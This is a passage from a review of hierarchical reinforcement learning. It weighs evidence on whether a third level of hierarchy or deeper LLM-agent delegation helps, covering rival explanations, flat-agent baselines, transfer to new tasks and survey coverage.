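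Papers on delegation usually give the main agent depth 0, so a limit of 2 allows three levels. Gandhi and colleagues allowed seven levels when training on the crafting game and thirteen in tests, and the agent delegated more deeply for deeper recipes. On questions about very long transcripts, almost all its successful runs used two of the three available levels. The model therefore learned to match its depth to the task. But the researchers compared delegation only with no delegation, so their results don't show how much each further level added.

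These chains also differ from most hierarchies discussed so far in using the same policy at every level. In the crafting game, a subagent does a smaller version of its parent's job, and the prompt recommends delegating. Gandhi and colleagues note that many real tasks instead divide into different kinds of work, such as searching, checking and writing.

*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the method by having the agent write weighted criteria for judging the subagent's work before delegating. Training rewards criteria that rank successful attempts above failed ones. The table gives average success rates on a version of the crafting game and on text-based coordination tasks.

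| Agent | Crafting | Coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, untrained | 23.1% | 13.0% |
| Delegating, untrained | 26.4% | 16.8% |
| Flat, trained (best of two methods) | 33.1% | 39.3% |
| Delegating, Gandhi and colleagues' training | 68.9% | 51.9% |
| Delegating, Lyu and colleagues' training | 74.3% | 65.1% |

Being able to delegate helped little until the model had learned how. However, each agent could take at most 20 steps, so delegating also gave the system extra steps, which may explain part of the gain. Gandhi and colleagues largely avoided this problem in the crafting game by allowing their flat agent 20,000 steps in tests.

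### Does deeper delegation help?

The direct comparisons of depth are less encouraging. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) introduced a similar way of delegating and reported results with two levels. Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, added a third without training the models to use it. On questions that require combining information from a long text, the scores were:

| Model | One level | Two levels | Three levels |
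|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

The third level lowered both scores, but Wang ran each condition once on 20 questions, so the drops amount to only one or two questions. Time increased much more. On a simple search task, DeepSeek averaged 89 seconds with two levels and 345 with three. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) also reports that letting subagents launch their own subagents tended to lower scores and use more tokens on two other benchmarks.

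A higher nesting limit doesn't guarantee a deeper hierarchy. *StateAct* (2026) compared several delegation schemes on computer tasks. The scheme without nesting scored best, but the agents that could nest never did, so the paper doesn't attribute the differences in score to depth. In *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026), agents free to delegate reached an average maximum depth of 2.9 across 14,148 runs.

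A long chain of agents does not necessarily contain many levels of abstraction. *Harness as a Language* (2026) describes a run in which an agent reached depth 66 by handing over to a new copy 65 times. Each copy had access to the full history, so the chain worked more like a relay than a hierarchy.

In theory, very deep delegation can solve problems that shallow delegation can't. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) studies models whose context holds at most $S$ tokens. It proves that with unlimited depth, such models can solve any problem that takes up to $2^{O(S)}$ steps of computation. With shallow delegation, the models can do no more than a single agent that regularly summarises its work, so adding only a third level makes no difference in this theory. The advantage appears when depth can grow with the problem, and it may require an exponentially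 deep chain. The proof concerns what a suitable model could compute, but training may not find such a model.

### How long current agents' tasks are

As of December 2026, the best language-model agents regularly complete programming work that would take an experienced developer at least a full day. Gandhi and colleagues list two widely used coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, as supporting one round of delegation, which gives two levels. They mark it as unknown whether these agents learned to delegate through reinforcement learning. Even without delegation, their own flat agent averaged 252 steps on the hard crafting tasks that it and their delegating agent both solved.

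Agents can therefore complete long tasks without an explicitly learned hierarchy of three or more levels. This weakens the argument that such tasks require one, but a hierarchy may still have formed inside the model. Kobayashi and colleagues found one layer of subgoals in networks that had only learned to predict the next step, and they cite evidence that a language model plans ahead when it writes rhyming poems. To find a third level, researchers would need to identify a slowly changing plan in the activations that governs a series of shorter subgoals, and then show that altering the plan changes which subgoals the model pursues but not its ability to reach each one.

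## Whether hierarchy itself explains the gains

A three-level agent explores differently from a two-level one, has more settings to tune, and usually has more parameters. Any of these differences could raise its score, and a two-level agent could often be given the same advantage.

| Rival explanation | How an extra level could bring it in | Comparison that would rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Better exploration | Upper levels commit the agent to one direction for many steps | Train agents of every depth on the same experience |
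| Multi-step learning targets | One upper-level update carries a reward back over many steps | Let the shallower agent carry rewards back equally far |
| More parameters | Each level usually has its own networks | Enlarge the shallower agent to the same total size |
| More tuning | Each level adds settings, such as the distance to subgoals | Spend the same number of trial runs on tuning each depth |
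| More training signals | Every level learns something from each episode | Match the number of updates, or give the shallower agent extra practice goals |

If the deeper agent still does better in one of these comparisons, the explanation being tested can't account for the whole gain. Most experiments that test such explanations compare two-level agents with one-level agents.

### Options that slow learning

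*The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Jong, Hester and Stone, 2008) questioned earlier reports that agents learn faster once they discover useful options. Agents in those earlier studies usually trained their new options with *experience replay*, which reuses stored experience for further updates, so the replay could have caused the improvement.

Jong and colleagues tested whether hierarchy itself explains the gains, using three agents on the four-room grid. All three used ordinary Q-learning for the first 20 episodes. One agent then continued with Q-learning. Another received options for walking to the four doorways, trained by replaying stored experience. The third replayed its stored experience with the same number of updates but created no options. Over 50 runs, both agents that used replay improved markedly and by the same amount.

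In another test, an agent started with perfect options for reaching the doorways and could still use every primitive action. It learned more slowly than ordinary Q-learning. The goal was at least five steps from any doorway, and the agent chose at random until it found the reward. If it chose evenly among four primitive actions and four options, it had only a 1 in 32 chance of taking five primitive actions in a row before an option took it back to a doorway, and those five actions also had to go the right way.

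The same options helped if the agent received them after 20 episodes, or couldn't use them in the room with the goal. They made no difference to agents that began by assuming every untried choice was excellent. Such an agent has to try all the alternatives before it settles on an option, so even an option that led straight to the goal didn't speed up learning.

Options helped under this assumption only if they replaced primitive actions. When an agent could use only options outside the goal's room and only primitive actions inside it, it learned very quickly because it could ignore most of the other three rooms. But Jong and colleagues point out that an agent would normally have to explore those rooms to discover that it could ignore them.

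A third level could make this problem worse, because its skills can carry the agent even further from an unfamiliar goal. In De Vries and colleagues' experiments, agents with more levels often took longer to find the goal for the first time.

### Flat agents that explore like hierarchies

Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, studied four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot had to walk around a U-shaped maze, push a block out of its way, push a small block to a target in the open, or do the same in a maze. Two-level agents such as HIRO could do well on these tasks, while ordinary flat agents made almost no progress in 10 million steps.

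The researchers considered two features of the upper policy. Its decisions last longer, and its actions are more meaningful because it chooses positions instead of joint torques. Each feature might help the agent explore or make training easier, which gave four hypotheses.

They first varied the length of HIRO's upper-level decisions, usually ten steps, separately for training and for exploration. In training, it mattered mainly that decisions covered more than one step. In exploration, longer decisions tended to help in three of the four tasks. But HIRO often made progress even when it set a new subgoal at every step, so the length of its decisions couldn't explain the whole gap.

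Next, they trained a flat "shadow" agent on 70% its own experience and 30% HIRO's. When its updates added up rewards over three steps, it matched HIRO on three tasks and fell slightly behind in the U-shaped maze. Flat agents with multi-step updates but without HIRO's experience made almost no progress. The flat agent could therefore learn the tasks, but it needed better experience.

Two further agents collected such experience without a hierarchy:

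- *Explore & Exploit* has one policy that learns the task and another that learns to reach randomly chosen positions. At regular intervals, the agent picks the task policy with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. It performed about as well as the two-level agents on every task except pushing a block through a maze.
- *Switching Ensemble* has five policies that all learn the task, and regularly switches to one of them at random. It performed about as well as the two-level agents on every task except pushing a block out of the way.

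Every policy in these agents chooses primitive actions, and no upper policy learns when to switch. Nachum and colleagues concluded that most of hierarchy's benefit in these tasks came from exploration. Longer decisions helped training only by providing multi-step rewards, and more meaningful actions had a negligible effect on it.

This is strong evidence that a flat agent can reproduce much of a second level's benefit. But neither flat agent matched the hierarchies on all four tasks, and each result averages only five runs. Both flat agents also worked best with separate networks for their policies, as HIRO did. Several specialised networks may therefore help even if none directs the others.

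Hierarchy may still be useful despite this result. Better exploration is one of the benefits its supporters claim, and hierarchical agents inspired the flat substitutes. Nachum and colleagues tested only two-level agents whose high-level decisions lasted a fixed number of steps, and they did not test transfer.

### Comparisons without exploration

*Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping* (Zhou and Kao, 2025) reports results for agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings. HIQL, the two-level method described earlier, succeeded 65% of the time in a giant ant maze, while the best of five established flat methods did so 16% of the time. Better exploration can't explain this difference, because these agents don't explore at all.

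In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether more data would let flat agents catch up. They generated up to a billion recorded steps for each of four tasks: arranging eight cubes with a robot arm, solving two button puzzles of different sizes, and walking a humanoid through a giant maze. The agents received exact states, so they didn't also have to learn to interpret images.

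A long horizon could make learning harder in two ways. When an agent learns values one step at a time, each update relies on an estimate that may be wrong, and the errors accumulate. The policy also has to learn which action suits each distant goal, and that mapping can be complicated even if the values are perfect.

To test how errors accumulate, the researchers built a row of up to 4,096 states with one correct action in each. An agent that updated over 64 steps performed much better on long rows than one that updated over a single step. Both agents' values satisfied their update rules about equally well, but the one-step agent's values were much further from the true values. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little.

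The table gives success rates on the main tasks at the end of training on 100 million recorded steps, averaged over four runs.

| Agent | Levels | Eight cubes | Smaller puzzle | Larger puzzle | Humanoid maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Imitation only | 2 | 26% | 6% | 4% | 27% |
| One-step values | 1 | 0% | 19% | 14% | 36% |
| Multi-step values | 1 | 0% | 71% | 21% | 91% |
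| HIQL | 2 | 8% | 9% | 9% | 76% |
| SHARSA | 2 | 36% | 96% | 64% | 53% |
| Double SHARSA | 2 | 22% | 94% | 72% | 68% |

SHARSA is the researchers' own method. Its upper policy proposes 32 subgoals that resemble the recordings, and a multi-step value function picks the best. Double SHARSA also uses values to choose primitive actions.

The humanoid maze results are good evidence for the sceptics. Multi-step updates raised the flat agent's success rate from 36% to 91%, with networks of the same size, and the flat agent then beat every two-level agent.

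The results on the cube tasks are good evidence for hierarchy, because every flat agent scored zero. The two imitation agents are the clearest comparison, since neither explores or learns values. Adding a second level raised the success rate from 0% to 26% on the cubes and from 6% to 27% in the maze, but helped little on the puzzles. SHARSA's large lead on the puzzles is harder to attribute to hierarchy, because SHARSA also differs from the flat agents in how it learns values and chooses actions.

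To test several rival explanations, Park and colleagues tried flat models with up to 591 million parameters (35 times the usual size), longer training, and other changes to the networks and settings. Some changes helped on individual tasks, but none worked as well overall as shortening the horizon. However, these tests mainly used the flat agent with one-step values, so they don't show how much a larger imitation agent would improve.

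Multi-step updates also have a drawback, because they assume that the recorded behaviour was good at every step they cover. If a robot took the right action and then wasted 20 steps, the wasted steps lower the estimated value of the right action. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that shortening the horizon can remove information that an agent needs to identify the best policy.

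None of the agents in these experiments had three levels. Park and colleagues say that two-level methods only reduce the accumulation of errors, and they call for a simple way to handle horizons of any length.

### Putting the hierarchy's benefit into a flat policy

Zhou and Kao looked for the source of HIQL's advantage and tried to reproduce it in a flat agent. Part of the advantage is a clearer learning signal. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$ and reaching the goal is worth 1. Moving one step closer raises the value by about 0.009 when the goal is ten steps away, but by only about 0.00007 when it is 500 steps away. Small errors in the learned values can easily hide the smaller difference.

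A flat agent that used subgoals to get this clearer signal succeeded 55% of the time in a large ant maze, compared with 16% for a similar agent without it. HIQL still reached 90%. Zhou and Kao traced the remaining gap to HIQL's practice on nearby goals. Almost any short stretch of a recording shows a reasonable way to get from its start to its end, while good examples for distant goals are much rarer.

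Their method, SAW, first trains a policy $\pi_{\text{sub}}$ to reach nearby goals. It then trains a flat policy $\pi$ to imitate it, partly by minimising

$$e^{\beta\,(V(w,g)-V(s,g))}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s,g)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{sub}}(\cdot\mid s,w)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $g$ is the final goal and $w$ is a state that came slightly later in the same recording. The first factor gives more weight to subgoals that bring the agent closer to the final goal, and $\beta$ controls how much more. The second factor measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ. After training, the agent needs only the flat policy.

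| Task | Best of five other flat methods | HIQL, two levels | SAW, flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, large maze | 83% | 91% | 90% |
| Ant, giant maze | 16% | 65% | 73% |
| Humanoid, large maze | 24% | 49% | 46% |
| Humanoid, giant maze | 3% | 12% | 35% |
| Robot arm with drawers, windows and buttons | 51% | 38% | 63% |
| Ant, giant maze from images | 47% | 6% | 10% |

These tests used the benchmark's standard datasets, which are much smaller than those in the previous table. SAW matched or beat HIQL on most tasks, so the agent doesn't seem to need a second level while it acts. But SAW still uses subgoals and a separate policy for nearby goals during training, so its results support the idea of dividing up long tasks.

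Generating subgoals also has a drawback. HIQL couldn't learn to predict subgoals as full states in the hardest mazes, so it predicts a compressed description instead. When Zhou and Kao used that description to train SAW's policy for nearby goals, performance fell. A three-level version of HIQL would need two policies that generate subgoals, so this problem could arise in both.

### Splitting a path without fixed levels

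Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), in *Transitive RL*, present a method that divides long paths repeatedly but has no fixed number of levels. It relies on the fact that the shortest route from $s$ to $g$ can't be longer than a route through some other state $w$. If an environment has no randomness and the value of a goal $d$ steps away is $\gamma^d$, then

$$V(s,g) \geq V(s,w)\,V(w,g)$$

The two sides are equal if $w$ lies on a shortest route. For example, with $\gamma = 0.9$, two four-step stretches each have a value of about 0.66, and their product, about 0.43, is the value of the eight-step route. The method can therefore learn the values of short stretches and combine them into longer ones. In the best case, it covers 1,000 steps in about 10 rounds of doubling, whereas one-step updates take 1,000 rounds. For a million steps it needs about 20 rounds, while an evenly divided three-level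 hierarchy would still have 100 decisions per level.

Searching all states for the best $w$ tends to pick one whose value is overestimated. Transitive RL avoids this by considering only states between $s$ and $g$ in the same recording. It outperformed earlier methods on difficult robot tasks of more than 1,000 steps. *GTRL* (2026) combines Transitive RL with one-step updates.

Like Silver and Ciosek's option models, the method builds long predictions from short ones, but the trained agent has a single flat policy. The method shortens the chain of updates but doesn't simplify the policy's task, and the difficulty of that task was probably the obstacle for the flat agents with eight cubes. It also applies only to reaching goals, and how much it shortens the chain depends on finding good intermediate states.

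A hierarchy may still be worth having if it provides several benefits together, such as exploration, simpler policies and coarse descriptions for planning. Success rates also don't measure how easily people can follow and correct an agent. Klissarov and colleagues add that this may be easier when the agent's decisions are steps like "reach the stairs" than when it only outputs forces at its joints.

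### Which explanations the deeper studies tested

The table applies the five rival explanations to the main comparisons involving three or more levels. "Not shown" means the published comparison doesn't separate that explanation from depth.

| Study | Exploration | Multi-step targets | Parameters | Tuning | Training signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy and colleagues | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Partly |
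| De Vries and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Does not apply | Not shown | Not shown |
| Riemer and colleagues | Not shown | Not shown | Partly | Partly | Not shown |
| Evans and Şimşek | Partly | Yes | Does not apply | Not shown | Not shown |
| Zhang and colleagues (H-JEPA) | Yes | Does not apply | Not shown | Not shown | Partly |
| SIHD | Yes | Does not apply | Yes | Not shown | Not shown |

For agents that learn from reward, de Vries and colleagues' test with shared experience comes closest to Nachum and colleagues' shadow test. Extra levels still helped de Vries and colleagues' agents, but those agents stored values in tables, so the result may not carry over to neural networks.

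Levy and colleagues gave agents of every depth hindsight goals, but each level also produced its own training records. Riemer and colleagues limited the number of skills the three-level agent had and chose settings separately for each depth.

Evans and Şimşek's two-level agent had the same skills as the full hierarchy, so its updates could cover equally long jumps. Nesting may help because calling lower skills provides extra training signals, but a two-level agent might get a similar benefit by updating its values for the shorter skills while a longer one runs.

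H-JEPA's results allow a rough check on whether the gains come from better training signals. If training with upper levels had mainly improved level 1, level 1 should plan well by itself. On AntMaze, level 1 alone did at most slightly better than a model trained with one level, so most of the gain there came from using the upper planners.

Researchers could extend the shadow test to Hierarchical Actor-Critic by training a two-level agent partly on a three-level agent's experience. If the two-level agent caught up, the third level would mainly be helping with exploration. If it still lagged, even with longer multi-step updates and larger networks, the case for the third level itself would be much stronger.

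## Whether deep hierarchies transfer to new tasks

Most comparisons so far measure how well an agent learns the task it trains on. A third level that barely helps on that task could still help enough on later tasks to be worth adding, depending partly on how much they differ from the earlier ones.

### Four tests and two measures

Suppose a robot has learned to deliver parcels in one building, with one level for moving its legs, one for crossing rooms and one for choosing a route. Its next task could differ in four ways, roughly in order of difficulty:

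| Test | Example | What might carry over |
|---|---|---|
| New goals | A parcel for a different room | Everything except the choice of route |
| New layouts | A different building | Walking and opening doors |
| New bodies or dynamics | Longer legs, or an icy floor | The choice of route |
| New domains | Assembling furniture | Very general skills, if any |

A new layout mainly causes problems for the upper levels, and a new body for the lowest, so an agent could pass the third test but fail the second.

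Transfer can be measured by the success rate on the new task without further training, or by how much less experience the agent needs to reach a given performance. *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that when the goal moved to a different room, a two-level agent that had already learned the first goal needed about 21% fewer episodes than a new two-level agent. This figure leaves out the episodes spent on the first goal, which is reasonable if the agent had to learn that goal anyway, but not if it practised only to build the hierarchy.

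The net saving subtracts the cost of learning the hierarchy. The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Flat | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes to learn the hierarchy | 0 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| Episodes for each new task | 1,000 | 400 | 300 |
| Total for 5 tasks | 5,000 | 8,000 | 11,500 |
| Total for 20 tasks | 20,000 | 14,000 | 16,000 |
| Total for 60 tasks | 60,000 | 30,000 | 28,000 |

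The three-level agent overtakes the flat agent on the 15th task. But the third level itself costs 4,000 extra episodes and saves only 100 per task compared with two levels, so it breaks even after

$$\frac{10{,}000 - 6{,}000}{400 - 300} = 40 \text{ tasks.}$$

If the third level is useless on half the new tasks, the average saving falls to 50 episodes and the break-even point rises to 80 tasks.

### Why upper levels are harder to carry over

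A higher-level skill works only where the skills it calls work. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a ready-made door-opening skill that fails on a stuck door, which needs an unusual push and jiggle. If a robot's skills for leaving a room and leaving a floor both call this skill, they fail there too. Suppose each call to a lowest-level skill in a new building has a 90% chance of working, independently of the other calls. A middle-level skill that calls three of them in a row then works 73% of the time, and a top-level skill that calls three such middle-level skills works 39% of the time.

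A change at a lower level can also cause problems even when every skill still succeeds. If longer legs let the robot cross a room in half the time, the upper levels' estimates of how long each route takes will be wrong. This resembles the non-stationarity that occurs during training, except that a new task causes it.

Nesting does make repairs easier. Evans and Şimşek point out that improving one skill immediately benefits every higher skill that calls it. Once the robot learns to open stuck doors, it can leave rooms and floors again. If the skills for leaving rooms and leaving floors each chose primitive actions directly, the robot would have to correct them separately.

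The upper levels' descriptions of the state can also leave out details that a later task needs. A description that ignores whether the lights are on works for delivering parcels but not for switching off the lights at night. If each level builds its description from the one below, a detail dropped at the second level is also missing from the third.

*Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trade-off in how coarsely an agent represents situations. A coarser representation makes more situations in different tasks look alike, which gives the agent more chances to reuse what it knows, but past a certain point what it reuses becomes less valuable. Two tasks also rarely share all their subtasks, so reuse often supplies a policy for only part of the new task. The paper proposes adding skills to create more chances for reuse without this loss of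 value.

Keeping too much can be just as harmful. In *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026), a language model proposes symbols and rules to describe simple game worlds, such as a symbol for "unlocked" that can apply to any door. An agent that kept only selected proposals succeeded about 48% of the time, without further training, in two new environments based on the game *Zelda*, compared with about 6% for a version that kept every proposal.

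### Skills defined from the agent's point of view

One partial answer is to describe skills using features that mean the same thing in every task. An agent usually learns its options in the state space of the current problem, such as positions on a map. A skill for reaching a door at a particular position is useless in a building whose doors are elsewhere. *Building Portable Options* (Konidaris and Barto, 2007) proposed learning options in an *agent-space* made of these shared features. If the features describe what a robot's sensors detect nearby, "go through the door ahead" can work in any building.

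Shared features can also help transfer other kinds of knowledge. In *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Shared Features*, Konidaris, Scheidwasser and Barto (2012) used them to learn a *shaping function*, which guides an agent by giving it extra rewards. A function learned from a sequence of tasks significantly improved performance on a later, related task.

*Learning Portable Representations for High-Level Planning* (James, Rosman and Konidaris, 2019) extended the idea from skills to the symbols an agent plans with. In its introductory example, a robot moves between the centre of a building and the ends of its corridors, and senses only nearby walls and windows. The robot learns symbols for a dead end, a junction with a wall and a junction with a window.

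These symbols would mean the same in another building, but they are not enough for planning. When the robot walks inward from a dead end, it reaches a wall junction half the time and a window junction the other half, depending on which corridor it is in. The symbols alone don't show which corridor that is, because all the dead ends look the same. James and colleagues therefore add a number to each symbol to show which part of the building it refers to. In a new building, the robot keeps its symbols and rules and learns only how the numbered parts connect. James and colleagues proved that this combination is enough to calculate how likely a plan is to succeed.

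The method was tested on ten tasks in each of two simulated environments. In one, a rod has to move along a track past blocks. In the other, *Treasure Game*, an agent explores a maze with ladders, doors and keys. The table gives the number of samples needed to learn a sufficiently accurate model of each task.

| Environment | First task | Later tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Rod and blocks | About 600 | About 330 after two tasks |
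| *Treasure Game* | About 1,600 | About 900 after four tasks, 700 after seven |

This is a clear saving on new layouts, and it starts early because the agent needs a model of its first task anyway. But people supplied the skills and chose the agent-centred features, so the figures don't include what it would take to learn either. The system also has only two levels, a planner and the skills it chooses.

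Adding levels may make this approach harder to use because higher-level decisions can depend on things the robot can't currently sense. The robot can sense most of what determines whether it can open the door in front of it, but the choice between the east and west staircases depends on parts of the building that are out of range.

### Deeper skill hierarchies on unseen tasks

Cannon and Şimşek note that earlier methods for learning several levels, including those of Levy and colleagues, Riemer and colleagues, and Evans and Şimşek, had not addressed the transfer of skills to new tasks. Their method, Fracture Cluster Options, builds skills from recurring patterns of action, which it selects with transfer in mind. It scores each pattern by the average of three quantities: its probability of appearing in the solution to a task, its share of all recorded patterns, and how varied its use is across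 solutions. For example, if a pattern appears in the solutions to 45 of 50 tasks, the first quantity is $(45+1)/(50+2) \approx 0.88$. The added constants make the estimate less extreme when there are few tasks.

Cannon and Şimşek compared agents with zero to three layers of skills, or one to four levels by the count used here. Each agent observed only the 7-by-7 area around it and the direction of the goal. The first experiment tested new goals. In each of three grid worlds, the method found skills from solutions to 50 tasks with different goals, and new agents then learned ten tasks with unfamiliar goals. The second experiment tested new layouts. The method found each layer of skills from 100 random 14-by-14 mazes, and new agents then learned unfamiliar mazes of the same size and larger 21-by-21 mazes. In both experiments, agents with more levels learned faster.

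These results are among the best evidence that extra levels can help on new tasks. But each layer added 20 skills, so the four-level agent had 60 skills and the two-level agent had 20. Each layer also required another round of training, which the learning curves leave out, so the net saving is unknown. The skills were also short. Each consisted of two actions or lower-layer skills, so even a third-layer skill lasted at most eight moves. The benefit may come more from having useful short routines than from planning on a much longer timescale.

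A third experiment used eight games from Procgen, a collection of video games that generate new stages automatically. The method learned two layers of 25 skills from 20 million steps on the first 100 stages of each game. Cannon and Şimşek then reset the policy that chooses among the skills and trained it for another 5 million steps. On later, unfamiliar stages, this three-level agent did better on average than two strong flat methods and a version of option-critic with 25 options. Cannon and Şimşek did not include a two-level version of their agent, so the experiment doesn't show what the third level contributed.

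### A three-level curriculum for mazes

Yang and Maggioni (March 2026) compare two and three levels on a new layout more directly. Their method, multi-level meta-reinforcement learning, turns policies at one level into single actions at the next. To predict what such an action does from each starting state, the method solves systems of linear equations for where the policy is likely to stop, how much reward it will collect on the way, and how much discounting will apply. The problem at the next level is again a Markov decision process, so the method can turn its policies into actions in the same way.

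Higher levels formally keep the same set of states, but the agent makes decisions in far fewer of them, only those where lower policies stop. The upper levels also have less randomness. In the main maze task, each attempt to open a door succeeds 90% of the time, but the door-opening skill keeps trying until the door opens, so at the top level, opening a door is a single action that always works.

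To make policies reusable, the method splits each one into a general *skill* $\bar{\pi}$ and an *embedding* $e$, which picks out the facts that the skill needs:

$$\pi(s,a) = \bar{\pi}\big(e(s,a)\big)$$

The door skill's only inputs are whether the agent is at the key, whether it is next to the door, whether it has the key, whether the door is open, and which action it is considering. Its rule is to go to the key, pick it up, walk to the door and open it. The same rule works for any door once an embedding specifies the key and the door, just as a function in a computer program works on whichever arguments it is given.

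The agent learned through a curriculum of four problems. Yang and Maggioni then changed the maze so that one door joined different rooms, the keys and the goal were in new places, and a door the agent could previously ignore was on the way to the goal.

| Problem | Levels | What the agent learns | In the changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk around one room | 1 | How to avoid obstacles | Reused |
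| Cross the maze with every door open | 2 | Which doors to go through | Solved again |
| Open one locked door | 2 | The order of the four steps | Reused |
| Reach the goal in the locked maze | 3 | Which doors to open, and when | Solved again |

With its old skills, the agent needed a few rounds of planning to solve the new maze. Yang and Maggioni report that stopping at two levels would take at least three times as many. This fits the length of the plans. From the farthest room, the agent must open three doors and then pick up the goal, which takes four actions at the third level. At the second level, each door takes four actions and the goal takes two, for a total of 14. The third level helps because the agent doesn't have to work out again how keys and doors go together.

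The agent had an exact model of every maze, so the gain is in computation rather than experience. Yang and Maggioni leave learning from experience to a follow-up paper. The mazes they tested are also small, though they expect larger savings in larger ones.

The designers supplied a "teacher" that chooses the problems and their order, provides the embeddings, and indicates which earlier skills could become actions at each level. The agent learns how to walk, how to open a door and which doors to open, but it doesn't discover that door-opening is worth treating as a separate skill. Yang and Maggioni attribute most of their computational savings to using the connections the teacher provides, and they plan to let the agent find these connections itself.

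The skill for walking around a room came from a different problem, in which the agent crosses a city by car or motorcycle and tries to avoid traffic jams. The teacher reused it in the maze by treating walls and doors as traffic. The agent also used a two-level rule for when to change vehicles in the city problem. When it transferred this rule to a map with many more congested roads, it solved the new map almost immediately.

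### Which tests three-level agents have taken

Other recent studies report transfer but don't compare hierarchies of different depths. *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model* (2026) describes AgentOWL, an agent that combines learned options with a world model. After training on 15 starting layouts of a block-stacking task, AgentOWL succeeded in all 100 attempts on a new layout, though testing on only one is a narrow test. In the Atari game *Private Eye*, when the researchers moved the agent's starting point, it learned one new option for returning to the usual start and could then reuse its old options.

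In *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026), a language model collects skills by experimenting with physics puzzles. Skills from three easier puzzles raised its success rate on a harder catapult puzzle from 11% to 44%, without any practice on that puzzle. This shows that the skills were useful, but not whether additional levels of hierarchy helped, because the comparison was with having no such skills.

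The table compares the main studies of agents with three or more levels on the four tests. "Partly" means that goals varied during training, but the researchers did not separately test the agent on unfamiliar goals.

| Study | New goals | New layouts | New bodies or dynamics | New domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dayan and Hinton | Yes | No | No | No |
| Levy and colleagues | Partly | No | No | No |
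| Riemer and colleagues | Partly | No | No | No |
| Evans and Şimşek | No | No | No | No |
| Zhang and colleagues (H-JEPA) | Yes, depth compared | No | No | No |
| Gandhi and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| Cannon and Şimşek | Yes, depth compared | Yes, depth compared | No | No |
| Yang and Maggioni | Yes | Yes, depth compared | No | No |

H-JEPA trains without goals, so every goal it is tested on is new, but it had only two levels on varied robot scenes. HERAKLES reused its skills for new goals, also with only two levels. Riemer and colleagues trained and tested on the same 21 Atari games. Evans and Şimşek's skills come from a map of one environment, so a new layout would need a new map and new skills.

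None of these studies tested a three-level agent with a new body or in a new domain. Yang and Maggioni came closest to a new domain by reusing a traffic skill in a maze, but the agent moved around a grid in both problems, and only the lowest-level skill carried over. *Option-GRPO* works with 12 unfamiliar software libraries, but it builds its options from each library's own functions, so it transfers the procedure for building a hierarchy rather than the options themselves.

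Transfer to a new body would be easier to test with existing methods. Researchers could lengthen the legs of Levy and colleagues' three-level ant and of a two-level ant, then retrain only the bottom level of each. If the three-level ant regained its performance with less training, its middle level would have learned something about crossing rooms that doesn't depend on the ant's legs.

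## What surveys of the field conclude

Surveys cover what researchers have tried and reported, so if few have tried a third level, surveys will contain little about it, whether or not it works. They are better evidence of what the field treats as standard, which problems reviewers consider unsolved, and how fast researchers are making progress on those problems.

### Two levels as the standard case

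In *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (1996), Kaelbling, Littman and Moore described a common design for hierarchical learners, in which a gating function decides which of a set of behaviours is in control, and each behaviour chooses low-level actions. This design has two levels by the count used here. They thought many other hierarchical methods fitted the same pattern. They judged that hierarchy often makes the solution slightly worse but can save a good deal of learning time, running time and memory.

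People supplied much of the structure in the systems surveyed. Maes and Brooks fixed the behaviours and had the agent learn the gating function, while Mahadevan and Connell fixed the gating function and had the agent learn the behaviours. In both cases, learning became more efficient after someone had built one of these two parts.

Barto and Mahadevan's *Recent Advances in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2003) is the usual reference for the next period. Klissarov and colleagues cite it for its comparison of formalisms for skills, and Bouvrie and Maggioni also refer readers to it. Several formalisms from that period, such as MAXQ and feudal learning, allow any number of levels, so researchers already knew how to describe a deep hierarchy, but learning one was harder. Bouvrie and Maggioni note that the options framework originally assumed a ready-made collection of skills.

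According to Fox and colleagues, by 2017 agents could learn hierarchical policies if people gave them state abstractions, waypoints, low-level skills or subgoals. Most methods that discovered the hierarchy without such help learned only two levels. Within about two years, Riemer and colleagues had developed nested options, and Levy and colleagues had trained robots with three-level hierarchies.

### How much attention hierarchy receives

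In *Hierarchical principles of embodied reinforcement learning*, an early version of a review later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Eppe, Gumbsch and colleagues (2020) tried to measure the field's interest in hierarchy. Of the 37 reviews of reinforcement learning they found published since 2015, only two had a word beginning with "hierarchic" in the abstract. The most cited review had a sixth of a page on the subject out of 16 pages, the second most cited never used the word, and the third had two-thirds of a page out of 85. Sutton and Barto's standard textbook covered hierarchies in two pages of its last chapter and described only one method, options, in any detail.

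Eppe and colleagues took this as a sign that researchers were struggling to learn useful hierarchies automatically. That may be true, but the page counts don't establish it. Reviewers may have had more to report about other topics, and a search for "hierarchic" misses abstracts that use "options" or "skills" instead.

Textbooks also vary in how much importance they give hierarchical learning. Plaat's *Learning to Play* (2026, with a preface dated April 2020) attributes superhuman play in chess and Go to heuristic planning, adaptive sampling, deep reinforcement learning and self-play, and does not list learned hierarchies of skills. Bista's *Reinforcement Learning: Comprehensive Guide to Modern Deep RL and Intelligent Systems* (2026) groups hierarchical learning with multi-agent and safe reinforcement learning, and includes it in a suggested reading path on the most important modern methods.

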